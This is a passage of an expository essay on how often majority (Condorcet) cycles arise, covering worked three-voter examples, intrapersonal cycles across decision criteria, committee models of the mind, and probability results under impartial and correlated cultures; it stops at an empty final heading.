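# How often majority cycles arise when voters' or criteria's rankings are correlated

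## Majority cycles and the idea of a mind as a committee

A majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, occurs when most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This can happen even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described the problem in 1785, and it later became one of the starting points of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective decision.

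The arithmetic of majority cycles is the same whether the rankings belong to several people or to one. A person who compares jobs by pay, interest and distance from home has three rankings and needs one decision. Some writers on motivation describe the mind itself as a committee of parts that want different things. Whether such a committee would run into cycles depends on how much its members disagree and how it settles their disagreements.

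### The three-voter example

The smallest case has three voters and three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with it:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin, because voters 1 and 2 prefer B. Yet C also beats A by two to one, because voters 2 and 3 prefer C.

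The cycle has three links: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nobody with a consistent ranking can accept all three, so each voter rejects at least one. Voter 1 rejects C over A, voter 2 rejects A over B, and voter 3 rejects B over C. Because each voter rejects a different link, every link keeps a two-to-one majority. If two voters had rejected the same link, it would have lost its majority and there would have been no cycle.

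If the group votes in two rounds, with the winner of the first round meeting the remaining option in the second, the order of voting determines the final outcome. C wins if the first vote is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is C against A. The option left out of the first round always wins, though no voter's ranking has changed.

A *profile* is the list of all the voters' rankings, such as the table above. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government uses this strict definition in its primer on voting methods, while the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also includes an option that ties with some of its rivals. The two definitions are equivalent when the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally.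 The three-voter profile has no Condorcet winner under either definition.

Not every cycle has that consequence. If all three voters put a fourth option, D, first, then D beats A, B and C unanimously and is the Condorcet winner, even though A, B and C still form a cycle beneath it. This is a *cycle lower down*, and a group that only needs to pick one option may never notice it. If all three voters put D last instead, the cycle is among the leading options and there is no Condorcet winner. This is a *top cycle*. A count of all cycles will be higher than a count of top cycles, but only top cycles leave a group without a majority choice.

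### How much the three voters agree

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is *Kendall's tau*. Take every pair of options, find the share of pairs that the two rankings order alike, and subtract the share that they order oppositely. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and exactly reversed rankings have a tau of -1. Three options make three pairs, so the sums for the example are short:

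| Voters | Pairs ordered alike | Pairs ordered oppositely | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B–C | A–B, A–C | 1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | A–B | B–C, A–C | 1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | A–C | A–B, B–C | 1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3 |

Any two of these voters disagree on more pairs of options than they agree on, and their average correlation of -1/3 is the lowest possible for three voters. On any pair of options, three voters either all agree or split two against one. A two-to-one split gives one pair of voters who agree and two pairs who disagree, and the example has such a split on every pair of options.

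Low agreement does not always produce a cycle, because the pattern of disagreement also matters. Three voters with the rankings ABC, ACB and BCA have pairwise taus of 1/3, -1/3 and -1. These again average -1/3, and every contest again ends two to one. But A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so the majority ranking is ABC.

A cycle can occur even when voters agree slightly on average. If one third of a large electorate holds each of the three rankings from the original example, the majorities are still two to one and still form a cycle. Two voters picked at random have a one-in-three chance of holding the same ranking, with a tau of 1, and a two-in-three chance of holding different rankings, with a tau of -1/3. The average tau is 1/3 - 2/9, or 1/9, which is mildly positive, so average agreement alone doesn't determine whether there is a cycle.

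### One person with several criteria

Suppose that somebody has to choose between three flats and cares about the rent, the journey to work and the floor space.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work | Floor space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40 minutes | 60 square metres |
| B | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 45 square metres |
| C | 1,100 | 25 minutes | 70 square metres |

Each column is a *criterion*, a consideration that ranks the options on its own. Rent ranks the flats ABC, the journey ranks them BCA, and floor space ranks them CAB, which are the same rankings as the three voters'. If the flat-hunter compares two flats at a time and takes the one that is better on more criteria, then A beats B (cheaper and larger), B beats C (cheaper and nearer), and C beats A (nearer and larger). The result is an *intrapersonal cycle*, a cycle in one person's pairwise preferences.

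A tenant in B who acts on these cyclic preferences will pay a fee to move to A, another to move from A to C, and a third to move from C back to B. The tenant will then have paid three fees to end up where they started, and would be willing to repeat the same moves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this substitution of criteria for people as a natural extension of the theory. The substitution matters there because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century. Arrow asked for a rule that accepts any combination of rankings, always returns a consistent ordering, respects unanimous preferences, gives no single voter all the power, and compares two options using only the voters' rankings of those two. With three or more options, no rule meets all these requirements. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except the consistent ordering, because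 it can produce cycles. If the same requirements are reasonable for criteria, then a person with several criteria faces the same difficulty as a parliament.

That is a substantial assumption. The best-known argument for majority rule between two options comes from the mathematician Kenneth May, who showed in 1952 that it is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when somebody changes their vote. Equal treatment is an attractive principle for citizens, but much less obviously so for criteria such as rent and floor space. Most people would say that one criterion matters more to them than another, or that a small difference in rent should count for less than a large difference in travelling time. A person who weights criteria or adds up the sizes of the differences is no longer taking a simple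 majority vote. The flat example describes one possible way of deciding, and it remains to be shown how often anyone decides like that.

### Sotala's bidding subagents

In a more ambitious version of the committee picture, the members are parts of the mind rather than columns in a table. Kaj Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019), a series of essays, develops one such version in detail. It argues that treating a human being as a single agent is a useful simplification that sometimes fails to predict what people do. Sotala uses the word "subagents" for components of the mind that act with some independence and may have different goals and beliefs, as when someone says that one part of them wants to leave and another part wants to stay. He adds that the parts may be more passive than the name implies, perhaps just different sets of beliefs that one system consults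 in turn. This makes no difference to voting theory, because a part needs only a ranking to count as a voter.

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala starts from the problem Condorcet raised, that many ways of combining several agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ordering. He notes that most people still manage their lives tolerably well, and offers two mechanisms to explain this.

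One alternative to voting is for a subagent to override the others. Drawing on Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, Sotala describes a default planning subagent, which looks for the best thing to do and does it, and "protectors", which can overrule the planner to keep the person out of situations that once proved catastrophic. In his example, a man called Eric learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so a protector makes him say yes to everything. As an adult, this leaves him with no time for himself. He then acquires two more protectors, and the arrangement works after a fashion. The second protector steers him away from people who might ask for something, and the third, which develops later, makes him exhausted and depressed so that he has an acceptable excuse.

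The other mechanism is bidding. Sotala borrows a model of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. Different brain systems send bids for or against an action, and a strong bid inhibits rival systems until one action dominates. He gives the example of a diner in Jurassic Park. While the meal is quiet, the hunger system's bids win and suppress the threat system. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system's bid surges and suppresses the hunger system, and the diner runs. Bids also carry different weights, so a survival system counts for more than one for creative exploration. On this account, akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, is a disagreement among subagents. Someone who keeps checking their phone while believing that they should stop has some systems that favour stopping and others that do not.

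Bidding looks more like voting than the override does, since several systems can combine behind one action. But a single heavily weighted bid can defeat several light ones, so it isn't simple majority voting. Sotala calls an agent coherent if it switches to a better strategy on becoming aware of one, which is different from having no preference cycles. The phone-checker fails that test without having cyclic preferences. The evidence for this picture is also fairly loose. It consists of a clinical model and some theories of action selection, and Sotala acknowledges that the exact neuroscience is only partially understood. This evidence makes inner disagreement plausible but doesn't establish what rule settles it.

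### Wentworth's committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agency, proposed a committee with a much more definite rule, under which all members must consent to a change. He started by asking what financial markets maximise. In his essay "Why Subagents?", he argued that a market of traders, each with their own utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), can be impossible to exploit even though the market has no single utility function of its own. He then extended the idea to minds, suggesting that human behaviour approximates the choices of such a committee.

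Suppose a committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and does not care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and does not care about pepperoni. They would accept a pizza with both toppings in place of plain cheese. But if they have pepperoni, the pepperoni-lover objects to switching to mushroom, and if they have mushroom, the mushroom-lover objects to switching to pepperoni. From the outside, the committee seems to prefer whichever of the two it already has. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that it will not exchange some pairs of options in either direction.

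A unanimous committee cannot have cyclic preferences, because it accepts a change only if no member loses by it and at least one gains. Each accepted change therefore raises the total of the members' utilities, so a series of accepted changes can never return to its starting point. Wentworth also argued for the converse, that a unanimous committee with enough members can reproduce any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. This claim is about behaviour, so it shows that a committee could have produced a mind's preferences, not that the mind contains one.

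Under the veto rule, the cycle in the three-voter example disappears. If the group has A and somebody proposes C, voters 2 and 3 are in favour but voter 1 objects, so the group keeps A. Each two-to-one majority has a dissenter, so every proposed change fails and the group keeps whatever it started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a version of this rule as Pareto dominance, and notes that it gives each member a veto and yields transitive but often incomplete preferences.

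Wentworth later changed his mind about part of this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, published four years after the original essay, he credits a colleague, Nate, with persuading him that incomplete preferences do waste opportunities. Here the two committee members are called John and David, and they score three of the pizzas as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
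| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so if anchovy is offered first, they can miss a route to pepperoni. They can fix this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first move with some probability and David gives up his on the second with some other probability. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. Once members have made all the worthwhile contracts of this sort, the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser. The argument relies on some strong assumptions, including that the members share the same expectations about future offers, and the essay presents it as an intuitive sketch, not a finished proof.

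The retraction has little bearing on whether cycles arise. The committee's preferences have gaps before the contract and none after it, but they aren't cyclic at either stage. Cycles can arise only if the mind settles its conflicts by something like a majority vote, with the outvoted members unable to block the result.

A committee can also set a threshold between majority and unanimity. A consistent ranking can support at most two of the three links in a circle of three options, so the average support for the three links cannot exceed two thirds. A committee that acts only on *more* than two thirds of its members' votes therefore cannot cycle among three options. The safe threshold is three quarters for a circle of four options and nine tenths for a circle of ten. As the number of options grows, the rule has to come closer to giving every member a veto, and the committee will more often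 do nothing.

If some inner conflicts are settled at the majority end of this range, the risk of a cycle depends on how the person's criteria rank the options. Theorists often start by assuming that all rankings are equally likely, which makes cycles probable in large groups. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer. So we need to know how much agreement, and of what kind, is enough to make them rare, which we can study with mathematical models and records of real votes. We also need to know whether one person's criteria, which developed together over a single life, agree to that extent.

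## How often cycles arise when every ranking is equally likely

In the simplest model of an electorate, each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three options, each of the six strict rankings has a probability of 1/6. Theorists call this model *impartial culture*. A *culture* is the probability distribution from which each voter's ranking is drawn, and this one is impartial because it favours no option or ranking. The model's only parameters are the number of voters and the number of options, so these two numbers determine the probability of a cycle.

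### Three voters and five voters

Three voters with six possible rankings each can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, all equally likely. We can count the cyclic ones by starting with the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each of these three results needs at least two votes, so at most one voter can reject it. Every voter must reject at least one result, because no single ranking can contain all three. Each voter therefore rejects exactly one, and a different one from the other two voters, as in the earlier three-voter example.

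The rankings that contradict just one link are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each voter must hold a different one, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, arises in another six profiles, which use the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. So 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, which is 1/18, or about 5.6%.

Five voters can form 7,776 profiles. Each link in a cycle now needs three votes, so at most two voters can reject it, which allows six rejections across the three links. Every voter rejects at least one link, so at most one voter can reject two. In 90 profiles, all five voters hold ABC, BCA or CAB, divided two, two and one. In another 180, four voters hold those rankings and the fifth rejects two links by holding a ranking from the opposite circle, such as CBA. Including the opposite cycle doubles the total to 540 profiles, which is 5/72 of all profiles,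 or about 6.9%.

Cycles become more common because a larger group can include voters who don't fit the pattern and still produce a cycle. *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) reproduces Condorcet's 1785 example with sixty voters. Fifty of them hold ABC, BCA or CAB (23, 17 and 10 voters respectively), and the other ten hold BAC or CBA. A still beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

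### The limit for a large electorate

Counting profiles is impractical for large electorates, so theorists work with *margins* instead. The margin of A over B is the number of voters who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. Each voter adds +1 or -1 to the margin with equal probability.

A single voter's contributions to different margins are correlated, however. In two of the six rankings A comes first, and the voter adds +1 to both A's margin over B and A's margin over C. In two more A comes last, and the voter adds -1 to both. In the other two A is in the middle, and the voter adds +1 to one margin and -1 to the other. The contributions match in four rankings and differ in two, so their correlation is 4/6 - 2/6 = 1/3. A voter who prefers A to B probably ranks A fairly high, and so has a two-in-three chance of preferring A to C as well.

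Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, proves that the correlation is 1/3 for any number of options. Two margins with no option in common, such as A over B and C over D, are uncorrelated.

When many voters' contributions add up, the central limit theorem applies. The margins, divided by the square root of the number of voters, come to follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with the same correlations as before. If two such variables have correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is

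1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

With ρ = 1/3 this comes to 0.304, which is the probability that A beats both B and C. The other two options have the same chance, and only one option can be the Condorcet winner, so a winner exists with probability 3 × 0.304, or 0.912. The probability of a cycle is what remains:

1 - 3 × [1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / 2π] = 1/4 - (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

A large electorate choosing among three options has a cycle about 8.77% of the time. The French mathematician G. T. Guilbaud first worked out this limit in 1952.

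Three pairwise votes can turn out in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. If the votes were independent coin tosses, each outcome would have a probability of one in eight, and cycles would arise 25% of the time. Under impartial culture, Harrison-Trainor calculates that each ranking has a probability of about 15.2% and each cycle only about 4.4%, so cycles arise about 8.8% of the time. They are less common because each voter's ranking is consistent, and some of that consistency carries over to the majority even though the voters have nothing else in common.

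With an odd number of voters, the probability of a cycle approaches this limit quite quickly and is already 8.2% with fifteen voters. With an even number, a pairwise vote can end in a tie, which can leave the group without a strict Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. The chance of a tie on any given pair is about 8% with a hundred voters. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) found in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that the probability of a strict winner approaches its limit with a correction that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters. The coefficient depends only on whether that number is odd or even. The figures that follow are for odd numbers of voters, which rule out ties.

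### More than three options

The number of options matters much more than the number of voters. The percentages below are the probabilities of having no Condorcet winner under impartial culture. They come from the probabilities of a winner that Harrison-Trainor compiled from several decades of exact and numerical calculations.

| Voters | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 6 options | 7 options |
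|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 22.4% | 28.1% | 33.0% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 16.4% | 23.5% | 29.5% | 34.6% |
| Large-electorate limit | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 36.9% |

With three options, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner rises by a little over half as the number of voters increases from three to infinity. With three voters, it more than quadruples as the number of options increases from three to seven. In a large electorate with ten options, it is 48.9%.

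A Condorcet winner becomes less likely as options are added because it has to beat every rival, and each new option is another rival. With ten options, the winner must win nine contests. If these were independent coin tosses, any given option would have a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine, and the chance that some option did so would be about 2%. The actual figure is 51%, because of the correlation of 1/3. An option that has already beaten several rivals is probably one that the voters happened to place high, so it has a good chance against the rest, and the chance of a winner falls more slowly as options are added.

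Apart from rounding, the four-option column is exactly double the three-option column. Let p be the probability that A beats two particular rivals, and q the probability that A beats three. Reversing every ballot turns a profile in which A beats all three rivals into one in which A loses to all three, so the probability of losing to all three is also q. By inclusion-exclusion, this probability equals 1 - 3/2 + 3p - q. Setting that equal to q gives 2q = 3p - 1/2. The probability of no winner is 1 - 3p with three options and 1 - 4q with four, and substituting for q gives 1 - 4q = 2 × (1 - 3p).

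The table leaves out cycles that lie below a Condorcet winner. With three options and an odd number of voters this makes no difference, since any cycle involves all the options. With four options, the majority results can take four forms:

| Majority results among four options | Condorcet winner? | Any cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| A complete ranking | Yes | No |
| A winner above a cycle of three | Yes | Yes |
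| A cycle of three above an option that loses to all of them | No | Yes |
| A cycle through all four | No | Yes |

With four options, the majority results form a complete ranking exactly when two of the options each beat both of the others. In the large-electorate limit this happens about 74% of the time, so cycles occur about 26% of the time. About 17.5 percentage points of that are top cycles, which leave no overall winner, and the other 8.5 are cycles lower down. Counting all cycles therefore gives a figure about one and a half times as large as counting only missing winners, for the same ballots.

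The gap widens as options are added. Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, quote earlier results for large electorates. With k options, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as √(8π log k) / k when k is large. The probability of a complete majority ranking falls much faster, exponentially in a power of k greater than one. With 27 options, a Condorcet winner still exists about a quarter of the time, although the majority preferences almost always contain a cycle.

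### A few voters with a long list

Most of these calculations are meant for elections, with many voters and a handful of candidates. Small groups choosing from many options are just as common. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, gives the example of friends searching many holiday rentals for one that no majority of them would swap for another.

Two economists, Mark Garman and Morton Kamien, conjectured in 1968 that if the number of voters stays fixed while the list grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero. Robert May (not the Kenneth May who proved the theorem about majority rule) confirmed this in 1971 and found the exact rate for three voters. Sauermann found it for every fixed odd number of voters. If there are 2k - 1 voters and n options, the probability of a winner is approximately

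C × n^(-(k-1)/k),

where C is a constant that depends on the number of voters. For three voters, k is 2 and the formula becomes about 2.78/√n. That is roughly 28% with a hundred options and 9% with a thousand. For five voters the probability falls as n^(-2/3), and for larger groups the exponent gets closer and closer to -1.

We can explain the three-voter rate by giving each option a position in each voter's list, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. If an option's positions x, y and z are all fairly small, the probability that at least two voters rank a given rival above it is about xy + xz + yz. To beat all of about n rivals, the option needs this sum to be no more than about 1/n, which usually means that all three positions are within about 1/√n of the top. With a hundred options, that is roughly the top tenth of each list. The chance that a particular option is placed this high in all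 three lists is of the order of (1/√n)³, or n^(-3/2). Since there are n options, the probability that one of them beats every rival is of the order of n^(-1/2). The exact constant comes from adding up all the combinations of positions, including those in which one voter ranks the option low and the other two rank it very near the top.

A larger electorate doesn't remove the problem. Pittel's *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner* (2025) proves that the probability of a winner tends to zero as the number of options n and the number of voters m both increase without limit, provided m grows much faster than n⁴. His upper bound on that probability is of the order of √(log n) × log log n / n, plus a term n²/√m, which tends to zero only under that condition on m. Similarly, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves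 that when people rank a language model's responses, a response that beats all the others by majority becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows.

### When every pairwise vote is nearly tied

The 8.77% figure is an average over electorates with both clear and very close results. Hazła and colleagues studied the close ones by keeping impartial culture but looking only at profiles in which every pairwise margin is small compared with the square root of the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, a typical margin is around 100 votes, so a margin of a few votes would count as small.

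They proved that in such profiles every pattern of pairwise results becomes equally likely as the electorate grows. With three options, two of the eight patterns are cycles, so a cycle arises with probability 1/4. Independent coin tosses would give the same probability, which correlation between the margins lowered to 8.77% in the earlier case. With k options, the probability of a Condorcet winner becomes k/2^(k-1), which is one half for four options and about 2% for ten.

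The correlation makes some combinations of large margins more likely than others. For example, a clear win for A over B tends to go with a clear win for A over C. But the correlation has little effect when every vote is close, because the bell curve is almost flat near the point where all the margins are zero. Close votes confine the margins to a small box around that point, and all combinations within the box have nearly the same probability. The eight patterns of results divide the box into eight equal parts, two of which are cycles.

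Hazła and colleagues note that their proof still works if one of the pairwise votes is unrestricted, so with three options, only two of the votes have to be close. If A and B are almost level, and so are B and C, the vote between A and C is equally likely to go either way, whatever happened in the other two.

The authors say that this case is natural to study because so many real elections are close. The theorem covers only close elections in which voters are independent and equally likely to hold any ranking, so it does not imply that a quarter of all close elections contain cycles. A real electorate can be close for other reasons. Suppose that it divides almost evenly between people who rank the options ABC and people who rank them CBA. All three pairwise votes are then nearly tied, but the slightly larger camp wins all three, so a cycle is impossible.

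### Why anyone uses the model

Critics of impartial culture usually object that no real electorate resembles it. In a group of a million voters, the model produces typical margins of about a thousand votes, or a tenth of a percentage point, on every pair of options. It has no popular or unpopular candidates, no parties and no shared opinions. Gehrlein and Lepelley cite two large empirical studies, by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues in 2006 and by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann in 2008, which found that real voters' preferences do not fit the model. Liu and colleagues also call the assumption strong and often unrealistic.

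Gehrlein and Lepelley accept all this. They call the empirical finding "extraordinarily unsurprising" and point out that nobody ever claimed the model was realistic. They defend the model because it has other uses.

One is to set a benchmark where data are scarce, using a formula that anyone can check. Elections rarely collect full rankings, and hardly any count the same ballots under several voting rules. Researchers often have to reconstruct preferences from partial information to find out whether there was a Condorcet winner. Regenwetter and colleagues themselves reported in an earlier study of four data sets that small changes in the reconstruction could alter the result.

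The model also lets theorists change one assumption at a time. They can introduce some dependence between voters, or make one ranking more common than another, and see how the probability of a cycle changes. In records of real elections, these factors tend to vary together. Theorists can also compare voting rules on the same hypothetical electorates, for instance by how often each rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

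Gehrlein and Lepelley argue that impartial culture gives a deliberately high estimate of how often cycles arise, because it makes every pair of options evenly balanced and cycles are more likely when contests are balanced. They reason that an event that is rare even under impartial culture should be rarer still in practice. They therefore treat the roughly 9% figure for three options as a significant overestimate of the real frequency, and conclude that cycles in three-candidate elections should be infrequent.

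Using the model's figure as an upper estimate works best for three options, and only if the model exaggerates the risk of cycles, which it does not do relative to every possible culture. The estimate becomes much less useful as the number of options grows. An upper estimate of 9% is informative, but one of 49% for ten options in a large electorate would be compatible with cycles being either rare or common. For a small group with hundreds of options, the model predicts that there will usually be no Condorcet winner.

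Sauermann remarks that groups of friends usually manage to book a holiday. She plausibly suggests that this is because some rentals are better than others, so the friends' rankings are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. She also observes that somebody who likes the beach will tend to rank all the beach houses highly, so how they order one pair of options is a clue to how they order others. Impartial culture excludes both kinds of regularity.

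## How correlation between rankings changes the odds

The two regularities that Sauermann describes make some rankings more common than others, so two voters agree more often than they would by chance. The effect on the probability of a cycle depends on the size of the group. In a large group, the random differences between voters average out, and a few general theorems cover nearly every case. With only three voters, these differences still matter, and the odds depend on the details of the culture.

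### Large groups reproduce their culture

If a culture's probabilities give a randomly drawn voter a 55% chance of preferring A to B, then A has a majority over B in the culture, and by the law of large numbers A will almost certainly beat B in a large enough sample of voters. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, used this to work out when large electorates choosing among three options can have cycles.

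Some cultures have majorities that run in a circle, including circles in which one or two of the links are ties. Large samples from a cyclic culture reproduce its cycle. For every other culture, the probability of a cycle provably falls to zero as the electorate grows, unless all three pairs of options are exactly tied in the culture.

To prove this, suppose that A is ahead of B in the culture. Because the culture's majorities do not form a cycle, either A is also ahead of C or C is ahead of B. If A is ahead of C, one of the two possible cycles requires C to beat A in the sample, and the other requires B to beat A. Both results go against a majority in the culture, so the probability of each approaches zero as the sample grows. The same argument works if C is ahead of B.

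Cycles can be rare even with about a thousand voters. Tsetlin and colleagues give the example of a culture in which at least ten percentage points separate every pair of options. The majority in a sample of 951 voters then ranks any given pair in the wrong order with a probability of at most about 0.1%. Three options form three pairs, so the probability of a cycle is at most about 0.3%.

That leaves the cultures in which every pair is tied, of which impartial culture is one. For voters with strict rankings, the probability of a cycle in these cultures depends only on how often each option comes in the middle. A voter's contributions to A's two margins differ only when A is in the middle, so if a proportion m(A) of voters put it there, the two margins have a correlation of 1 - 2m(A). The limiting probability of a cycle is

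1/4 - [arcsin(1 - 2m(A)) + arcsin(1 - 2m(B)) + arcsin(1 - 2m(C))] / 2π.

Every ranking has exactly one option in the middle, so the three proportions add up to 1, and so do the three correlations. Tsetlin and colleagues showed that the formula gives its highest probability, the impartial value of 8.77%, when all three correlations are 1/3. If half the voters put B in the middle and a quarter put each of the others there, the probability is 8.3%. If 80% of voters put B in the middle and 10% put each of the others there, it is 5.7%. It is zero if B is always in the middle, and also if B is never there and the other two options share the middle equally.

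The theorem also covers voters who rank some options equally. Tsetlin and colleagues had in mind a 1995 study in which Bradford Jones and colleagues simulated electorates of just over a million voters. Allowing ties within a ranking reduced the frequency of cycles from 8.8% to 5.6%, which Jones and colleagues presented as a benefit of making the model more realistic. But according to the theorem, almost any change to impartial culture would have reduced the figure, realistic or not, so the reduction is poor evidence that the model with ties describes voters well.

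For more than three options, the claim that impartial culture is the worst case is only a conjecture, because a proof seemed intractable. The main argument for it is that any cycle includes a cycle of three options, so the worst culture should be one that maximises the risk of a cycle among every three options.

Even with three options, the result holds only in the limit. Tsetlin and colleagues give a culture in which ABC has probability 1/2 + 2ε, while CAB and BCA each have probability 1/4 - ε. A beats B and B beats C by about three to one, and A is slightly ahead of C. For any fixed ε above zero, the probability of a cycle eventually falls to zero as the electorate grows, but it can still be well above zero in a large electorate. With ε = 0.01, C has 48% support against A. C wins a majority over A, which completes a cycle, in about a third of samples of 101 voters and in about one in 30,000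 samples of 10,001 voters.

A small enough ε brings the probability of a cycle close to one half only when the group of voters is fairly large, although the paper claims this for any given number of voters. As ε approaches zero, the probability approaches 18.75% for three voters and 29.3% for five, still well above the 5.6% and 6.9% for impartial culture.

### A slight push in either direction

The philosopher Christian List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how far a culture must differ from the impartial one before the familiar result stops applying. He used a test for three-option cycles that he credits to Nicholas Miller.

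Opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, cancel out in every pairwise vote, so we can cross out voters in opposite pairs until no such pair remains. The original profile has a cycle exactly when the remaining voters hold all three of ABC, BCA and CAB (or all three of their opposites) and no ranking has half or more of the remaining votes.

In Condorcet's example of sixty voters, 23 rank the candidates ABC, 17 BCA, 10 CAB, 8 CBA and 2 BAC. Eight of the ABC voters cancel with the CBA voters, and two of the CAB voters cancel with the BAC voters. This leaves 15 voters with ABC, 17 with BCA and 8 with CAB. None of these groups reaches 20, half of the remaining 40, so there is a cycle.

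In a large electorate, the proportions holding each ranking come close to the culture's probabilities, so the same test applies to the culture itself. Suppose ABC becomes slightly more likely than 1/6 and CAB slightly less likely, while the other four rankings stay at 1/6. A and B are still tied, but both are ahead of C, so the probability of a cycle tends to 0 as the electorate grows. Suppose instead that ABC, BCA and CAB all rise by one percentage point and their opposites all fall by one. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 51% of the vote, and the probability of a cycle tends to 1.

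List describes impartial culture as an unstable limiting case, since arbitrarily small changes can raise or lower the probability of a cycle. He thinks a fall towards zero is more typical, partly because its conditions are easier to meet and partly because observers rarely report cycles, but he treats this as an open empirical question.

A large sample from impartial culture departs slightly and at random from equal proportions of the rankings, and every direction of departure is equally likely. Since 8.77% of these samples contain cycles, 8.77% of the possible directions lead to a cyclic culture and the rest lead away from one. Real voters may depart in some directions more often than others, but only a fairly narrow range of directions leads to cycles.

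So far every voter has drawn a ranking from the same culture. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) drops this assumption by using smoothed analysis, a method developed to explain why some algorithms run faster in practice than in the worst case. An imaginary adversary tries to cause a cycle by choosing a probability distribution for each voter from a permitted set, and each voter then independently draws a ranking from their assigned distribution. The adversary can coordinate the assignments in any way, so the voters' underlying preferences may be heavily correlated, but each distribution must give every ranking at least some minimum probability.

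Xia proved that, for a fixed number of options, the highest probability of a cycle that the adversary can achieve either falls exponentially as the electorate grows or does not approach zero. It falls exponentially if no mixture of the permitted distributions has a majority cycle, counting a tie as a link in either direction.

If every permitted distribution has majorities for A over B, B over C and A over C, then so does every mixture of them, and the adversary can't make a cycle likely. But if the adversary can make any ranking the most likely one for any voter, then a third of the voters can lean towards ABC, a third towards BCA and a third towards CAB, which creates a cycle that noise doesn't remove. A large electorate with diverse voters is therefore safe from cycles only if the voters have enough in common to rule out such a mixture.

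### Why homogeneity is an imperfect guide

One measure of agreement that might by itself predict how often cycles occur is the sum of the squares of the six rankings' probabilities. This sum is the chance that two randomly chosen voters hold the same ranking. It is 1/6 under impartial culture and 1 when everybody agrees.

In *Social homogeneity and Condorcet's paradox*, Fishburn and Gehrlein (1980) examined this measure for three-candidate elections. They found that greater homogeneity reliably reduces the limiting probability of a cycle in *dual cultures*, where each ranking is as likely as its reverse. They also found that no more general restriction on the probabilities guarantees this relationship.

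One limitation of homogeneity is that it doesn't depend on which rankings are common. For example, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give a homogeneity of 3/8 whichever rankings they belong to. Three voters form a cycle 18.75% of the time if those rankings are ABC, CAB and BCA, but never if they are ABC, ACB and BAC, because a three-voter cycle requires either ABC, BCA and CAB or ACB, CBA and BAC.

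To remove this effect, Fishburn and Gehrlein averaged the probability of a cycle over every way of assigning the same six numbers to the six rankings. Even then, for every odd number of voters from three upwards, greater homogeneity can go with more cycles. For example, one electorate might split evenly between two rankings, while in another 70% hold the same ranking and 6% hold each of the other five. The second is slightly more homogeneous (0.508 against 0.5). But three voters drawn from it form a cycle 1.6% of the time, while three drawn from the first never do, because they would need three different rankings.

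For three voters, Fishburn and Gehrlein proved that the range of possible averaged probabilities of a cycle shifts lower as homogeneity increases, although the ranges for different levels of homogeneity can overlap. This shift no longer holds for large electorates, where they found only a partial tendency for cycles to become less common.

### Three voters who copy one another

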